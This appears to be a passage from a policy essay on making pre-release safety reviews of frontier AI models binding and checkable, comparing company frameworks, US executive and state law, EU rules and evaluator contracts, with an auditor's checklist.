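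Banking regulators found that they had required approval for too many model changes. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA) said that the large number of "material" changes had strained supervisors. Under the revision proposed in the EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), many changes that used to need approval would need only notification, according to the summary site regalert.today (2026), while rebuilding a model or fundamentally changing its definition of default would still need approval. An AI company that restarted its review for every adjustment would probably have the same problem, with far fewer reviewers.

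The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they carry. For example, the plan for software that looks for tumours in X-rays might allow the company to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of images doesn't fall. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make that change without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as looking for a different disease, would usually need one.

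| Rule | Comparison | Smaller change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for AI | A reference model whose risks the company has judged acceptable | Less testing; the company justifies its decision | Full risk assessment before release |
| EU rules for bank models | The model the supervisor approved | Notify the supervisor | Get the supervisor's approval |
| FDA change plans | The device the FDA authorised | Follow the authorised plan | Usually apply again |

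The FDA's method is the closest to the procedure proposed here, because the company commits to tests and pass marks before it knows the results. This makes it harder to dismiss a bad score afterwards. The method works best for predictable changes, though, and a company cannot know in advance what its reviewers will find. But it can predict the likely kinds of repair, such as stricter filters or a short round of extra training, and agree on the tests for each.

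### Updates after release

A company should use the same procedure after release, when it may change a model many times. Under the code, a company must update its risk report if further post-training, new tools or more computing time for each answer materially change what a model can do or how it behaves. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full risk assessment before customers get the new version, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

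A company should keep the previous version ready for use. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it still had a better-behaved version to restore, but the switch took a day. A company could rehearse the switch and decide beforehand which signs of trouble would trigger it.

Small updates also give a company a way to avoid review. Suppose a change would raise the rate of some harmful answer from 3% to 12%. With a two-point margin, it would fail. But if the company made the change in six steps of 1.5 points and compared each version with the one before, all six could pass, given enough test prompts. The company might do this without meaning to, since engineers who release an update every fortnight may never look at the total change. The rule for the five-day tier compares each update with the last fully reviewed model, so the second step would fail because it is three points above that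 model.

A company can also split a change across parts of the system. In March it might train the model to find software flaws better, in April give it a tool for running programs, and in May loosen a filter for business customers. Each change might look minor to the team that approves it, but together they could create a capable hacking tool. Reviewers therefore need a log of every change to the released system, and they should run the fixed set on the whole system, including its tools and filters, as well as on the weights alone.

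Some changes will build up without affecting the score on any test in the set, so the company also needs a limit that doesn't depend on scores. Anthropic's policy included one when it released Opus 4.1. The policy called for new comprehensive testing once a model had become notably more capable on relevant automated tests, equivalent to four times the effective computing power, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and Anthropic ran lighter tests voluntarily. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development, and a company could reasonably choose three. Because the limit counts accumulated work, a company can't put off testing by dividing that work into smaller releases.

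## Who can make the guarantee binding, and how to check it was kept

A 20-day minimum review period or a limit on accumulated changes is useful only if a company keeps to it when a launch is running late. The company can commit to this in its own safety policy, agree to it with a government or an evaluator, or be required to do it by law. These arrangements differ in whether they guarantee any review time, whether they cover the version that customers get, and what happens if the company doesn't comply.

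### Company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing the most serious risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares early versions of these frameworks, describes rules on when and how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. None of the three companies is known to guarantee reviewers a minimum number of days or to promise that they will test the exact version that ships.

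The frameworks mostly specify what should trigger a test. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers new frontier models and changes large enough to make an earlier assessment out of date. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before the outside launch of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around risk reports that it publishes every few months. A company could follow all three policies and still give its outside evaluators two days with an old checkpoint.

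A company can also change its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. After Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in August 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects the company to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. A company would face the same pressure to shorten a review period in the week before a launch. To make its promise credible, it could commit to applying any cut to the period only to models it has not yet begun to train.

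### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer.

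This waiting period doesn't guarantee a review, but it could still help reviewers. For two weeks, capabilities researchers have to leave the model alone while safety staff can work on it. But that is only ten weekdays, half the European figure, and engineers can presumably keep adjusting the model during that time. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. If it ended the wait early, the main consequence would be embarrassment, though Anthropic is now a listed company, and shareholders might sue over a knowingly false public statement.

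Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. The proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and would let a qualified agency extend that period substantially. Sixty days include at least 42 weekdays, enough for a 20-day outside review and five protected days for internal reviewers, with time left for repairs. If the law also required companies to finish the review within the wait, reviewers would get their time without delaying research further. Otherwise, a company could spend the whole wait preparing the launch.

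Most of the critics' replies concern how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, likes the idea but wants a longer period. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from a speculative model and are highly uncertain. They also don't measure the wait's value for review. Testers could benefit from two months with a dangerous model before it helps build its successor, even if progress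 hardly slows.

Other critics doubt that companies should set the terms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", because job candidates and customers reward them and rivals then copy them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. The published record shows no sign that one company's longer testing window led the others to match it.

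### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, doesn't require any company to let the government test its models. The White House text allows access for "up to 30 days", but some summaries omit "up to". Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "a window of 30 days", and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes 30 days of access before public release. Someone who read only these summaries could easily think the order guarantees 30 days of access, when 30 days is the maximum.

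According to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, Trump had planned to sign the earlier 90-day draft on 21 May but abruptly rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Washington Technology attributes the postponement to industry concerns about overregulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the final order "gets the balance right".

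OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that summer exposed some of the gaps. It began with a two-week gated rollout, while the government was still drawing up its framework. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the episode showed nobody had defined when a review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She also notes that about 100 organisations had early access to models under this informal process, with no published criteria for choosing them. A gated rollout lets some customers use the real product before the public can, but they are not reviewers, and nobody is required to delay the launch because of what they find.

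De Mooy wants a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would protect companies from open-ended delay, and it could be combined with a minimum. Thirty calendar days contain between 20 and 22 weekdays, so a government could promise developers a decision within 30 days and still give testers 20 business days, if access worked from the start and there were no public holidays. Testers currently have no guaranteed minimum. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if reviews are too short to identify the risks.

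The White House has kept the framework secret, and De Mooy reports that the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. So outsiders may not learn how long a government review lasted, let alone which checkpoint it covered. De Mooy suggests publishing each year how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, none of which would reveal a classified test.

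In September the White House added an agreement with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, auditors will need a standard, and review time would be one of the easier requirements to include.

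### Contracts with evaluators

A contract is the simplest way to make a promised review period binding. Outside evaluators already sign agreements before they get access, but these mainly protect the company's secrets. The US government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its standards institute access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that even these did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

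The table shows terms that an evaluator could ask for.

| Subject | What the parties agree | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Access dates | The period starts when the evaluator's acceptance test succeeds and lasts 20 business days | A clock that runs while the logins don't work |
| Version notice | The company identifies every version it supplies and reports any change within one business day | A silent replacement halfway through |
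| Lost time | Each day without access moves the earliest release decision back a day | A late handover that shortens the review |
| Right to publish | The evaluator may publish its access dates, versions, interruptions and limits without approval | An evaluator who cannot mention that it had three days |
| Use of the evaluator's name | The company may mention the review only alongside those dates | A launch post that advertises a token review |
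| Payment | The full fee is due whatever the evaluator finds and however early the company ends the review | Financial pressure on the result |

The reviewer's right to publish matters most, because it doesn't require the company to reveal secrets and it lets outsiders judge whether the company kept the rest of the guarantee. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company may reasonably check a report for confidential technical details, but these don't include the date a reviewer's login started working.

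Ordinary legal remedies work poorly when a developer cuts a review period short. A non-profit that received five days instead of 20 has lost little money, so a court would probably award it little, and an evaluator that sues a developer is unlikely to be invited back. The parties could agree a fixed payment for every missing day, but it would have to exceed what the developer loses from a day's delay. If the new model brings in $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, a developer that paid $1 million for each missing day would still gain by launching early. The payment should go to a third party so that the evaluator doesn't profit from a short review.

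Automatic consequences are more practical. If the company decides before day 20, the evaluator publishes the dates, and the company loses the right to call the model independently tested. That penalty works only if the company values the claim, but companies that hire outside evaluators generally do.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require outside testing or set a minimum review time, but if a company wrote a 20-day minimum review period into its framework, California could enforce it.

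The law also requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Extent" could include the number of days and the version tested, though a company might argue that it only has to name the evaluator and add a sentence. A company can also be penalised for a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who assess such risks if they report a violation, which could help an internal reviewer whose manager cut the review period short.

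The law may unintentionally encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises nothing specific has little to break. A company can also amend its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could drop the 20-day minimum, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Requiring notice before any reduction takes effect would close that loophole.

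Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Its maximum penalty is higher than California's, at $3 million for repeat violations, but it doesn't set a review period either.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record on these laws in a post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had drafted something stronger than SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He regards SB 53 as a start, and says that Anthropic has since helped pass the country's strongest AI safety law, in Illinois.

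### The European code and the AI Act

The European Union comes closest to a legal minimum. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show by other means that it meets the same duties.

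The 20 business days are only an example, so a company that allowed 12 would not automatically have broken the Act. The Commission would have to argue that the evaluation as a whole was inadequate. The rules are somewhat firmer about the version tested, because a deliberate material change requires a full risk assessment before customers receive the new version.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for answering a request with misleading information, such as an invented access date.

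The instruments differ so much in force because of the sums involved. The table uses a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual turnover that would earn an extra $10 million for each day it launched earlier.

| Instrument | Minimum review time | Version tested | Largest penalty | Launch delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy alone | None known | The company chooses | None | None |
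| Executive Order 14409 | None; a maximum of 30 days | The access clause doesn't specify | None | None |
| Contract | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
| SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the framework promises | $1 million per violation | 2.4 hours |
| RAISE Act | None | None specified | $3 million for a repeat violation | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | 20 business days, as an example | New assessment after a material change | $1.5 billion | 150 days |

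By this arithmetic, a company that skipped a five-week review would gain $350 million. The largest European fine would outweigh that gain if the company thought its chance of receiving the fine was above 23%. California's fine would not, even if a court counted each of the 25 missed business days as a separate violation. The company could also be sued if the model later hurt someone, and the victim's lawyers could cite its published promise of a 20-day review and an access log showing only six days. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

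### Proposals for a stronger American law

The proposals in Amodei's essay go well beyond current American law. In the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or third parties they license. Companies would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports all of this, but expects disputed judgements about risk to be unavoidable given the state of the science.

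A power to block dangerous models doesn't by itself protect review time, and may even make a short review more attractive to companies. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone has to find evidence of a threat that large, and testers who get three days are less likely to find it, so the company is more likely to be free to launch. Amodei has since said that the draft was never meant to be a complete bill, that its limits on state laws were too broad and that he had not read it.

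The law would therefore need a consequence for an unfinished review as well as for one with alarming findings. The simplest would be to bar a company from releasing a model until reviewers have had the full review period, whatever they have found so far. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* takes a similar approach, making deployment conditional on an independent finding that the model meets a standard companies cannot negotiate down under competitive pressure.

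In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that the rest of the proposal depended on. When the review period starts and which checkpoint is reviewed are details of the same kind, which tend to be settled last.

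Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate, but any bill still needs the president's signature. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Anyone who wants a guarantee for models released next spring will have to rely on contracts and on specific promises in the frameworks that California can already enforce.

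### What the industry objects to

Companies have mostly objected to mandatory review in general, and seldom to a fixed number of days for evaluators, but their arguments apply to both.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, refused to sign the European code in July 2025 because he thought it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He is partly right about the uncertainty, since the code leaves companies unsure how few days would be enough. That is a reason to write a firmer rule, with a defined start and a lower tier for small updates, because a manager can plan a launch around 20 days much more easily than around "adequate" time.

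In 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon opposed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Fifty different state rulebooks would be a burden, but minimum periods are easier to reconcile than most rules because a company that meets the longest one meets them all. Different definitions of day 1 or of a material change would cause problems, so the states should copy those from one another. A binding rule might slow innovation, but it would at least delay rivals equally.

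Amodei objects to giving an agency unlimited discretion over releases. He argues that officials who never have to justify their decisions may end up more lenient than officials who must defend them in court. He acknowledges that this looks like a company protecting itself. It is still a good argument for a minimum period, which leaves little to discretion and which a judge with no knowledge of AI can check by counting the days between two dates.

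The shortage of testers is harder to answer. A former White House official wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that most of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared, and doubted that the administration had the expertise to produce a good safety standard soon. A mandatory review with nobody to carry it out would only delay the launch. Licensing private evaluators, as Amodei suggests, would help. If no outside evaluator is available, the company's internal reviewers should use the review period, and the company should say publicly that no outsider took part.

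### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should start with records made for other purposes, because these are harder to tidy up afterwards than a summary written for the audit.

| Record to request | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Server logs from the company and the evaluator's own logs | When access first worked, how heavily reviewers used it and when it failed |
| The contract and any changes to it | What time was due and who controlled publication |
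| Signed hashes from the freeze and from release day | Whether the files match |
| The log of changes, with each classification and retest | What changed after the freeze and who judged it minor |
| Minutes and messages about the release decision | When executives really made up their minds |
| Launch bookings, customer commitments and press briefings | Whether the date had become too expensive to move |
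| Every draft and final report, with the company's replies | Whether findings arrived in time and what happened to them |
| Exceptions, with their reasons, limits and end dates | Whether the company set the rule aside openly |
| Internal reviewers' work schedules | Whether their protected days were free of launch work |

The auditor can then compare the dates. Suppose a company announces that an evaluator in London had 20 business days with its new model in March 2027. The company sent the logins on Monday 1 March, but the evaluator's test prompts first worked on Wednesday 3 March. New weights arrived on Friday 12 March. Executives decided on the evening of 24 March to release the model, and the evaluator delivered its final report on 30 March. Good Friday and Easter Monday fall on 26 and 29 March, so neither counts as a business day.

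| What the auditor counts | First day | Last day | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's claim | 1 March | 30 March | 20 |
| Working access before the decision | 3 March | 24 March | 16 |
| Working access to the released weights before the decision | 12 March | 24 March | 9 |

The company's count is correct, but the evaluator had only 16 days in which its work could affect the decision, and it had the weights that went on sale for only nine of those days. If the new weights were a targeted repair, nine days would satisfy the five-day rule for such changes. The early decision would still break the guarantee, and the final report came two business days too late to affect it.

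Several other signs suggest that a review period exists mainly on paper:

- The evaluator's logs are nearly empty until the last few days, perhaps because of a low cap on use or missing documents.
- The company grants itself an "urgent" exception for most of its major releases.
- The same people who answer for the launch date classified every late change as minor.
- The evaluator's report names a different version from the one in the register, or names none.
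- The public summary doesn't mention time, and the contract gave the company a veto over its wording.
- No review has ever delayed a launch or changed a model.

The last sign is informative only over many reviews. If one review in five should find a problem serious enough to delay a launch, ten in a row would pass without a delay about 11% of the time by luck. Twenty in a row would do so about 1% of the time, so an auditor who sees that should ask the company to explain it. There may be a good explanation, such as the company finding its problems early, on practice checkpoints.

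Readers of a system card shouldn't need an auditor to learn the basic facts. For each outside evaluator and each internal review team, the card should disclose:

- the first day of working access, the day of the release decision and the business days between them;
- an identifier for every version tested, and the number of days with the released one;
- which results come from earlier or less restricted versions;
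- every change after the freeze, with the tests that reviewers repeated;
- interruptions, limits on use and requested materials that the company withheld;
- any exception to the minimum period, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it;
- the reviewers' own statement on whether they had enough time, and whether the company could edit it.

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra already contains many of the dates, so publishing them is possible. The entry for the London example could be short: "The evaluator had 16 business days of working access before our decision, nine of them with the released weights. We had promised 20. Its final report arrived after we had decided."
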